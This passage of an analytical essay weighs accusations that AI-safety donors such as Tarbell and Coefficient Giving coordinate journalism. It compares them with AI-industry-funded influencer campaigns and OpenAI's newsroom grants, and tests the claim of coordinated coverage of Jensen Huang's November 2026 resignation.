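The sponsored videos are advocacy, because a group with a political aim pays for a message, helps to shape it and asks the audience to act. The Rational Animations video even fits the definition of coordinated messaging, since the sponsor and the channel agreed on what to say. Nobody has shown that reporters' funding comes with the same conditions, so the videos are not evidence that reporters are given a message too. Tarbell's fellows take guidance from the editors of the newsrooms that host them.

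ControlAI tries to influence reporters. It says its outreach to them has led to 22 publications about the risk from superintelligence, including some in TIME and the Guardian. ControlAI could count an article if it emailed a reporter to offer an interview with Miotti, even if it paid her nothing and never saw a draft. Companies' press offices make similar offers every day. The count is therefore not necessarily an admission that ControlAI places stories, though a critic could read it that way. The outreach also suggests that reporters don't follow ControlAI's instructions, since a group that could give them orders would not need to persuade them.

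The Future of Life Institute deserves more suspicion here than ControlAI, because it pays creators and has also given money to Tarbell. Its *AI Narrative Project* (2026) lists a $250,000 grant, published in May 2026, to "engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media". The summary does not mention newsrooms. If some of the money reached reporters, the terms of their contracts would matter a great deal. The sponsor, writers and rounds of feedback for the Rational Animations video are on the public record, but no comparable record has emerged for a news article.

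### OpenAI's money for local news

OpenAI has also funded journalism. In 2023 it gave the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for OpenAI's technology. In July 2026 it promised $5 million more over two years, plus $3 million in credits, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The cash totals $10 million, the same amount Tarbell has pledged for AI journalism by the end of 2027.

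The first deal paid for direct grants to 31 newsrooms, which built tools for fundraising, data analysis, translation and civic information. The newsrooms were not paid to write about OpenAI. The credits are partly a way for OpenAI to find customers, because a newsroom that builds its tools on ChatGPT may keep paying for it after the credits run out.

OpenAI and Microsoft fund a second programme through the Lenfest Institute. Each company promised $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits, according to Nieman Lab. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* reported that each of the first five newsrooms would get $500,000 to hire an AI fellow for two years. The Seattle Times planned to use AI in advertising sales, and Chicago Public Media planned to use it for transcription and translation. The deal gives the companies no access to the newsrooms' archives.

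Lenfest fellows build software and don't write news, but the argument about selection still applies. Newsrooms had to propose a project that used AI, and an editor who distrusted AI would be unlikely to do that. Lenfest's director, Jim Friedlich, said the programme would help newsrooms "explore, implement and advocate for AI business solutions". If Tarbell had said that its fellows would advocate for AI regulation, critics would often quote the statement.

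A researcher would need the same kind of comparison as for Tarbell's fellows to find out whether the money makes newsrooms less critical of OpenAI. OpenAI has a reason to seek goodwill, since the New York Times and other newspapers are suing it over copyright. But Tom Rubin, its head of intellectual property and content, presents the deals as part of its mission.

OpenAI's agreement with Axios is harder to classify as technology funding. In 2025 the company agreed to help pay for new local editions of Axios in places such as Pittsburgh and Kansas City, in a deal that also gives it access to some of Axios's archives. The money supports news reporting, though about cities rather than AI. Axios disclosed the agreement at the foot of its article about the American Journalism Project and said that it has editorial independence, much as Tarbell's partner newsrooms do.

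Ownership gives more power than a grant, because an owner can replace the editor. The Inquirer's article on AI-safety influencers discloses that the Washington Post, which apparently produced the report, has a content partnership with OpenAI. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, owns the Post, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. The Lenfest Institute owns the Inquirer, which is one of the five newsrooms with a fellow paid for by OpenAI and Microsoft. The disclosure mentions neither connection, although the article discusses both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nothing in the article suggests that the owners influenced it, but a critic who expects TIME to explain Tarbell's donors should also expect the Inquirer to explain these connections.

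### Influencers for the AI industry

The closest counterparts to ControlAI's videos come from political groups with backers in the AI industry. The largest of these groups is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with $100 million for campaign donations and digital adverts. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Two years before the launch, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the firm, wrote that AI-risk experts were "paid to be doomers".

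Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future whose purpose is to advertise for federal AI rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and planned to spend millions on adverts supporting data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Its cash was more than six times the maximum the Future of Life Institute said it might spend on Protect What's Human.

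Most of Build American AI's donors are unknown. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of American nonprofit that can campaign on issues without naming its donors. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found election filings showing that Leading the Future paid Build American AI $500,000, or 1% of the $50 million. ControlAI's American arm is also a 501(c)(4), so it can keep its donors private too.

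Build American AI also pays influencers, as Wired reported in 2026. In the first phase of its campaign, lifestyle influencers praised American innovation. In the second, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, influencers were encouraged to say that China's progress in AI could threaten Americans' jobs, data and security. Marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video, according to *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider. The agencies supplied sample lines, including one in which a parent worries about China getting her children's data and says she is on "team USA".

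This campaign, like ControlAI's, paid for a message and helped to write it. The disclosure was worse in at least one case. Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million Instagram followers, marked her post as an advert without naming the sponsor. The Insider later found that the post now named Build American AI. Both campaigns also appeal to fear, ControlAI's to fear of superintelligence and Build American AI's to fear of China.

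OpenAI told Wired that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no money. That is consistent with Brockman's donations, which he and his wife made personally. It is fair to separate Brockman from OpenAI, as it is to separate Jaan Tallinn from the Future of Life Institute, but in both cases the connection is relevant to readers.

The sponsors of a larger set of posts are less certain. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Some of the articles defended selling Nvidia's chips to China and others attacked "AI doomers". The reporter, Philip Dowdell, found that the shortened links in the posts passed through a tracking address before reaching the article. Many then led to pages with a tag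 naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. He counted at least two dozen AI campaigns, and only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

The links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence about who paid for them. Most of the posts carried no disclosure. One was labelled an advert and mentioned Build American AI, which connects that group to one campaign, not all of them. Several campaigns promoted Nvidia's interests, but that alone doesn't show Nvidia paid for them. A day later, Radauskas (2026) repeated the findings under the headline *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, which presents the payments as fact, although Model Republic had called them only likely. Urban Legend declined to comment.

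Some of the promoted articles may also have been adverts. Trending Politics filed four of its five pieces in these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells adverts written in the style of editorials, published an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours. This looks more like payment for coverage than anything in the Tarbell case, though these are small partisan sites and not national newsrooms.

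The table sets out the main payments on both sides.

| Who paid | What for | Sum | Who shaped the content | What the audience could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Sponsored YouTube videos | Not public | Sponsor and creator, in the Rational Animations video | Credit at the end of that video |
| Future of Life Institute | Online creators | $100,000 a month planned | Creators, within the institute's priorities | Disclosure required |
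| Future of Life Institute | Adverts for AI regulation | Up to $8 million | The institute | Public announcement |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $10 million, plus $8 million in credits | No coverage bought | Public announcement |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Lenfest programme | $5 million, plus $5 million in credits | No coverage bought | Public announcement |
| Build American AI | Influencers' posts | $5,000 a video offered | Agencies suggested lines | One post named the group only after an edit |
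| Urban Legend's clients | Posts on X | Not public | Unknown | Usually nothing |

AI companies spend far more on selling their products. Generative AI platforms spent over $1 billion on digital adverts in the United States in 2025, according to Mint's *Tech giants offer up to $600,000 to promote AI*, which cites figures from CNBC. Microsoft and Google have paid individual creators between $400,000 and $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. The platforms therefore spent as much on adverts in one year as AI-safety donors gave in grants over a decade, by David Sacks's $1 billion estimate. The sums are not directly comparable, because adverts for a chatbot don't argue about regulation, but the industry has had the money to reach the public.

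### The accusers' own interests

Several of the people making these accusations have a stake in the argument. Jordan Schachtel, who wrote in The Dossier that Tarbell pays for fear, is a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action. Model Republic describes the group as hiding its donors and having links to Sacks, and found that Urban Legend's influencers had promoted Schachtel's articles. Schachtel accuses donors of secretly buying opinion about AI, but he may have benefited from undisclosed payments himself, though there is no evidence that he arranged or knew about them. Sacks has since started his own AI super PAC.

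The AI industry's critics have interests too. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, an AI-safety watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed. Tarbell publishes Transformer, which accused Build American AI of passing off a mailing list built mostly through paid adverts as a grassroots movement. ControlAI also plans to gain supporters through adverts and hopes to turn its existing ones into "a significant grassroots movement". But Transformer also reported in the same article that Public First Action, which says it is fighting "Big Tech", has only one disclosed donor, the AI company Anthropic.

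These interests are a good reason to check claims that rest on an accuser's judgement, such as Dowdell's decisions about which posts were "likely" paid, or the average price per article that Schachtel gave without showing how he calculated it. But they don't justify rejecting a payment that other people can verify. Schachtel's employer has no bearing on whether Tarbell made its grants, and anyone can follow Dowdell's links, whatever the Midas Project thinks of OpenAI.

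## Coverage of Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026

The critics' most specific claim of coordination concerns a few days in November 2026. On 9 November, the editor of Transformer, the Tarbell Center's publication, called on Jensen Huang to resign as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. On 10 November, four Tarbell fellows published articles about the scandal surrounding Huang, each in a different outlet. In Amuse on X, Alexander Muse summed up the articles as "one day, one message". Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had left.

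In September, Kevin Bass, the researcher who counted the segments on catastrophe in *Machine Gods*, had suggested a motive for the accused.

### The "Anthropic Network"

Bass posted his theory on X on 14 September under the name kevinnbass (2026) and asked Congress to investigate. He describes a loop in which Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, owns shares in Anthropic and supplies most of the money for groups that warn about AI. When Anthropic grows, the foundation has more to give, so the groups grow and frighten more people. Bass thinks this fear makes Anthropic's models sound powerful and leads to regulation that favours the company, so Anthropic grows again. His main examples are the Tarbell Center and METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. He accuses such groups of "selling the problem, and then selling the solution", with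 money from the same shares.

Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic's first funding round, according to Amuse on X, and Moskovitz also served as an observer on the company's board. Bass says the nonprofit Good Ventures received Moskovitz and Tuna's stake in early 2025, when it was worth an estimated $500 million. By his own estimate, the stake was worth more than $7.7 billion in September 2026, about 15 times as much. Freedom Bunker, citing the New York Times, says only that the stake was worth billions after Anthropic's stock-market debut in November.

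Moskovitz and Tuna no longer get richer when this stake gains value, because their foundation owns it and an American charity can't hand its profits to its founders. The foundation can still spend the gains on more AI-safety grants, which is enough to support Bass's argument. Muse and Freedom Bunker report neither the value of Tallinn's shares nor that he has given them away, so he may still gain personally if their price rises.

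A 1% rise in Anthropic's share price would add $77 million to the $7.7 billion stake, more than three times everything Coefficient Giving has given Tarbell. Articles that caused such a rise would be an excellent investment, but Bass offers no evidence that frightening articles do so. They could just as easily lower the price, since frightened voters may demand laws that slow down Anthropic along with its competitors.

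On the day of Anthropic's debut, Moskovitz told the New York Times, according to Freedom Bunker, that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and he urged Anthropic and every other leading laboratory to slow down. An investor has obvious reasons to describe his motives this way, and the appeal carried little risk for him if nobody was going to act on it. Still, it would be a strange thing to say if he wanted the share price to rise.

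The theory also can't explain why the donors started funding AI-safety work. Open Philanthropy was funding it, including at OpenAI, years before Anthropic existed. The theory might help explain why funding has grown so much, because Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Tarbell in February 2026, about a year after the shares went into the nonprofit.

Bass overstates how closely these groups depend on Anthropic. He writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but the link he describes runs from Anthropic's share price to a foundation's wealth, then to METR's funders, and then to METR. He also thinks the groups would be crippled or die if Anthropic failed. But Good Ventures has paid out more than $8 billion on Coefficient Giving's advice, according to Amuse on X, and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook. Losing the Anthropic shares would shrink the foundation's budget a good deal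 without necessarily ending its grants.

### Huang's resignation and return

Bass wrote his post before the Huang scandal, but it gave critics a reason to think the donors would welcome Huang's resignation. Anthropic had lobbied the Trump administration for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Nvidia was the loudest opponent of those limits, according to Muse. Freedom Bunker adds that Huang was a prominent critic of talk about AI's dangers and had feuded publicly with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

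The New York Times published the first story on 29 October. It was about Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia's chips. American officials suspected Megaspeed of getting chips into China, which the company denies. Muse notes that none of the story's six reporters was a Tarbell fellow.

Huang said at the time that his dealings with the executive were "completely normal and not unusual". On 8 November he admitted to an affair in a message to Nvidia's employees, but did not confirm specific details, according to Croucher (2026) in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*. Nvidia's board opened an inquiry the same day. On 11 November the New York Times reported a second affair, with an executive who reported directly to Huang, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang’s recklessness leaves Nvidia with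 no good options*. The board accepted his resignation that day and Nvidia announced it on 12 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026), which cites the company's filing.

Huang was away for 11 days. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board* reported his return on 23 November, hours after President Trump called for it. The board said senior government officials had helped convince it that he posed "no national security risk".

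The allegation that the former Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence remains unproven. According to Croucher, an American intelligence memo suggested that China might have recruited her, but the Trump administration had not reached that conclusion, and Beijing called the claims a smear. Around the day of Huang's return, the Wall Street Journal qualified the allegations further. According to Muse's account of the Journal report, she had been in contact with Chinese intelligence, but some officials thought the links circumstantial, and the government lacked conclusive intelligence that Beijing had told her to collect information on Huang or that she had passed on any secrets. Freedom Bunker made the stronger claim that there was "no evidence" Beijing had tasked her. A week later, though, Global Rift's *The Man Nvidia Couldn't Let Go* (2026) reported that officials had told Congress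 they had no evidence that Beijing directed the affair.

The table sets these events beside the coverage that Muse and Freedom Bunker attribute to Transformer, Tarbell's fellows and *Machine Gods*.

| Date (2026) | Events | Coverage with Tarbell support |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | New York Times publishes its first story | None listed |
| 4 November | – | *Machine Gods* first covers the story |
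| 8 November | Huang admits to an affair; board opens an inquiry | None listed |
| 9 November | Reports say Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials about their Megaspeed inquiry | Transformer calls for Huang to resign |
| 10 November | Board announces outside lawyers for its inquiry | Four fellows publish articles |
| 11 November | New York Times reports a second affair; board accepts resignation | A *Machine Gods* host predicts that Huang will step down |
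| 12 November | Nvidia announces the resignation | Kevin Roose records a solo essay for *Machine Gods* |
| 23 November | Board reinstates Huang | A fellow at The Dispatch publishes an analysis the next day |

Tarbell's fellows were busiest just after Huang's admission, when other reporters had the same news to work with. A plan agreed in advance could also produce this pattern if the planners were waiting for an opportunity. The timing alone therefore can't show whether the coverage was planned, and the content of the articles is better evidence.

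### What Transformer and the fellows wrote

In *Jensen Huang should resign*, Transformer's editor, Hashim (2026), argued mainly from Huang's duties as a chief executive. He said that an affair with a senior executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, was a conflict of interest. Under Nvidia's code of conduct, staff with such a conflict must withdraw from decisions about the matter. Hashim did not know whether Huang had done so, or whether he had told the board. Hashim also argued that Huang and Nvidia's spokesman had falsely assured the press that the dealings were normal, and that Huang, at least, must have known this was false.

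The article never mentions extinction or any other danger from AI. Its argument also doesn't depend on espionage, because Hashim wrote that the affair would be unacceptable even if the woman were an ordinary civilian. The Wall Street Journal's later report therefore didn't undermine most of his argument. He did overstate the allegation near the start, where he wrote that the government believed she was a spy. Talking Points Memo's *NVIDIA’s Perfect Storm Swirl Around Trump and the AI Industry* described the view of American intelligence in almost the same terms on about the same day, so Tarbell's publication was not alone in the error, if it was one.

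Hashim's article carried no note about funding. Transformer promises one when it covers its funders, and Nvidia is not a funder, so he followed the rule, but the rule is too narrow for this case. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors had moved into a nonprofit a large stake in a company that opposed Nvidia over export controls. Hashim's article mentioned Nvidia's position on those controls. He should have told readers about the stake, for the same reason that NBC should have told its readers about the Future of Life Institute's gift.

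The four fellows wrote about different subjects. According to Amuse on X, Robert Hart argued in The Verge that Huang's conduct had endangered America's position in the AI race. Greta Reich covered the affair's national-security risks for USA Today. Jack Kubinec wrote in The Dispatch that the affair could reshape the fight over chips, and Chong Ming Lee explained in the South China Morning Post who the former Megaspeed executive was.

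The four items on that list don't seem to share one message. The point of Hashim's article was that Huang should resign, but Muse doesn't claim that any of the four called for this, and by Muse's description none was about extinction. Three share the theme of national security, which was also the theme of the New York Times's reporting and the subject of the board's inquiry. The fourth sounds like the kind of background article newspapers publish when an unfamiliar person suddenly becomes famous.

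Hashim also wrote that national security was getting most of the attention, and he deliberately built his argument on something else. If he was telling the fellows what to argue, at least three of them didn't follow him. Muse cites no unusual phrases, mistakes or figures that appeared in all four articles but nowhere else, which would be a better sign of coordination.

### How surprising four articles would be

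Muse treats four articles in one day as too many to be a coincidence. Whether they are depends on how likely each fellow was to write about Huang that day anyway. He counts 24 working fellows. Suppose that each had a 20% chance of publishing something on the story on 10 November, independently of the others. The chance that exactly three would do so is

2,024 × 0.2³ × 0.8²¹ ≈ 0.149,

where 2,024 is the number of ways to pick three fellows out of 24. The same calculation for none, one and two gives 0.005, 0.028 and 0.081. The chance of four or more is whatever remains:

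1 − (0.005 + 0.028 + 0.081 + 0.149) ≈ 74%.

On that assumption, four articles would be expected. If each fellow had only a 10% chance, the probability would fall to 21%. At 5%, it would be about 3%, so four articles would be surprising.

The higher figures seem more realistic for that day. The Tarbell Center places fellows in newsrooms from September to May, so the new class was already covering AI in November. Huang ran what had until recently been the world's most valuable company and had admitted to an affair two days earlier. Joan Ferris's editor at the *Courier* would surely have asked her for something. But fellows working on long investigations or for science magazines would have been much less likely to publish anything about Huang that Tuesday.

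The calculation also assumes that the fellows acted independently, but they all read the same news, which makes several articles on one day more likely. Muse also chose 10 November after seeing when the articles appeared. Even if each fellow had only a 5% chance of publishing an article each day, ten working days would include at least one day with four or more articles about 26% of the time.

Muse found that seven of the 24 current fellows (29%) had bylines or credits on the story within four days. Bass counted 16 pieces from seven fellows over a longer period, plus four from a former fellow at NBC News, according to Freedom Bunker. The two counts can't be added together because they cover different groups of seven. Bass's list includes Newcomer and Scientific American but not The Verge or USA Today.

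The fellows should be compared with AI reporters who had no money from Tarbell. The four fellows who wrote about Huang on 10 November were 17% of their group. If a researcher found that 34 of 200 other AI reporters had also written about him that day, the shares would be equal and Muse's argument from the number of articles would fail. If only ten had, the fellows' rate would be more than three times as high, but the researcher would still have to check whether that was because the fellows worked for outlets that publish more daily news. Neither Muse nor Freedom Bunker reports such a count.

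Examples from other writers can't replace a count, but they show that writers needed little prompting. The day before the four articles appeared, Talking Points Memo asked why a government so hostile to China had loosened controls on the chips behind America's lead in AI. Dubitsky (2026) wrote in *Nvidia* on 11 November that Huang must go. Thorbecke, in *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window*, thought the reports had undone years of Huang's arguments for selling chips to China. In *Jensen Huang Resigns After Having Another Affair*, the blogger thezvi, who shares the donors' fears, listed further coverage, including from the finance podcast Odd Lots, the columnist Matt Levine and *The Daily Show*.

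Some of these writers disagreed with the AI-safety donors about policy. In *Jensen Huang Has No One to Blame But Himself*, Shultz (2026) thought Huang had been right to lobby for looser export controls but still blamed him for losing his job. Croucher complained that "doomers cry catastrophe" and concluded that America should build AI faster. If writers with those opinions also found Huang's conduct alarming, the fellows could have reached the same view without a donor's instructions.

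### The shared expert

Reich and Kubinec both quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. According to Muse, the foundation and Tarbell both list Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among their supporters. He writes that readers who saw both articles were watching "one donor circle talking to itself through three letterheads".

Muse is right that two articles quoting the same person contain one expert opinion, not two. That would be true even if Fedasiuk had no funding. The shared donors give readers another reason for caution, but they don't explain why both reporters called him. He may have been well known on the subject or easy to reach. If Tarbell had recommended him to its fellows, perhaps during their training course, that would be evidence that it influences which experts they use, but Muse doesn't say whether Tarbell did.

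Bass's own records weaken the idea of a closed circle. The analyst he found most often in his wider search of the coverage works at the Council on Foreign Relations, as Freedom Bunker admits, and the Council is not one of the organisations that Bass and Muse complain about. One expert shared by two articles is also a small sample.

Muse also points to people at think tanks who attacked Nvidia online. Alec Stapp of the Institute for Progress, which has received $21.5 million from Coefficient Giving, wrote of a cover-up and blackmail. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which has received $34.2 million, told his followers it was confirmed that China had recruited a spy. If Muse reports that accurately, Wildeford went well beyond the evidence. Muse found no evidence that either of them had publicly disclosed the funding.

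The Institute for Progress has a closer tie to the donors than any Tarbell fellow does. According to Muse, one of its founders, Caleb Watney, is also Coefficient Giving's managing director of public policy, so it is reasonable to ask whether he discussed the Huang affair in both roles. His two roles are not evidence of what four reporters in four newsrooms were doing, and the grants paid for years of policy research, not for posts on X.

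### *Machine Gods* and the Huang story

*Machine Gods*, the NPR podcast that Tarbell helped to launch, covered the scandal in five of its first 11 episodes, all between 4 and 18 November. If the show released episodes at an even pace from its launch on 21 October to 20 November, about five would have come out in those two weeks, and nearly all of them would have covered the scandal.

On 11 November Roose told his co-host Casey Newton that the affair "might be the most significant intelligence operation since the Cold War", according to Freedom Bunker. In his solo essay the next day he compared it to a leading scientist on the Manhattan Project having an affair with a German suspected of helping the Nazis. He conceded that the analogy was imperfect but called it "the right scale". The Wall Street Journal's later report made both comparisons look excessive.

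But Roose also told listeners that Huang had wanted minimal export controls long before the relationship began, which counts against the idea that a Chinese agent had changed his mind. A host following a script to discredit Huang would probably have left that out.

The choice of guest on 18 November matters more than the number of episodes. The show introduced Ben Buchanan as the architect of the original chip export controls, and he also advises Anthropic. Newton told listeners this and said that his own fiancé works there. Buchanan had also run a project at CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy launched with $55 million in 2019, according to Freedom Bunker. So a show that received money from Tarbell discussed Nvidia's troubles with a guest who advises one of Nvidia's opponents on chip policy. Newton's disclosure was good practice, but a guest without such ties would have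 helped the audience more.

This looks like selection, but it is unclear who did it. Roose and Newton could have chosen the same guest for *Hard Fork*, their previous show, without Tarbell's money. Freedom Bunker reports that two episodes paired the Huang story with a segment on catastrophic danger from AI. The pairing might have encouraged listeners to connect the two, but both subjects were in the news.

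### Whether the coverage brought Huang down

Freedom Bunker stresses that Transformer called for Huang's resignation three days before he quit. The board had announced its inquiry before Hashim published anything, and on 8 November it still said it had confidence in Huang. By the evening of 11 November it had accepted his resignation. In between, the New York Times reported the second affair. The Hindustan Times article suggested that this affair might be the one that forced him out, and thezvi wrote that the board had been preparing to remove him.

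Nvidia gave no reason for the resignation in its announcement. *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong* (George, 2026), published in Fortune, defended the board against the charge that it had given in to a "woke mob" and argued that it had finally recognized a national-security problem it had neglected. Investors were also putting pressure on the company. Nvidia's market value fell by as much as $855 billion in less than a week, according to The Vanguard USA, which gave the directors a strong reason to act without any newsletter's advice.

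The same fall in Nvidia's shares counts against the theory that Anthropic's investors were behind the coverage. Anthropic was about to go public and priced its shares on 18 November, six days after Nvidia announced the resignation. The Hindustan Times asked whether the wider AI boom could survive the shock. Anyone holding billions of dollars of Anthropic stock would have had good reason to want calm markets that week. Anthropic is also an Nvidia customer, as Hashim notes, so trouble at Nvidia could have disrupted its supply of chips.

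Critics could still argue that Anthropic would benefit in the long run from stricter controls and a weaker Huang. Jacobin's *The Jensen Huang Scandal* (2026), written from the left, called the affair a boon to other enormous AI companies and to people who want a harder line on China. That may be true, but Anthropic could pursue its policy goals more directly by lobbying. According to Freedom Bunker, it had paid $1.63 million since April 2025 to two lobbying firms with connections to Trump, and these payments are public. One firm was run by a former chief of staff to Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and both reported lobbying the National Security Council, which Rubio leads.

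If donors did organise a campaign against Huang, it failed quickly. Trump says he "convinced" the board to take Huang back, according to Global Rift, which adds that Trump's accounts had traded tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia stock. Critics who worry about hidden financial interests in the Huang affair should consider Trump's as well. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reported that the board's independent investigation would continue, so Huang's return did not clear him of every accusation.

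### Replies and unanswered questions

Freedom Bunker quotes the most explicit accusation of coordination, from an X user who wrote that Tarbell fellows and grantees at seven outlets had published "a coordinated wave of anti-Huang pieces". The list includes The Guardian and NBC News, where Muse identifies only former fellows, and Platformer, which is Newton's newsletter. The more former fellows, grantees and people at think tanks critics include in the network, the easier it is to find several members covering the same story, whether or not anyone planned it.

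After quoting the accusation, Freedom Bunker concedes that "no grant record ties a dollar to a specific episode or article" and that the New York Times broke the story. Grant records were unlikely to show such a link, because a foundation would not list an article about Huang as the purpose of a grant it made months before the scandal. No critic has produced a message in which the fellows, Hashim or Tarbell's staff agreed on what to publish.

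Tarbell says that its donors "have no editorial control" over fellows or grantees, which answers an accusation about donors but not one about Tarbell's own staff. Freedom Bunker includes no reply from Hashim or the fellows about the November articles. Tarbell could address the accusation by letting an outside journalist read what its staff sent to fellows between 8 and 10 November. If the messages contained no suggestions about Huang, the critics' remaining evidence would be the articles, which differ in subject, and their date, which the news can explain.

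Muse notes in Amuse on X that the House of Representatives asks expert witnesses about federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not about large gifts from American philanthropies. He wanted experts to name their main funders before testifying at the hearings on Huang in early December, and to say which of their claims rested on documents they had seen themselves. His proposal doesn't depend on proving coordination, and it would have been useful in a case where people repeated an unproven spying allegation as fact. It would be fairer if it also covered think tanks that take money from Nvidia, Anthropic or any other company with an interest in who can buy the chips.
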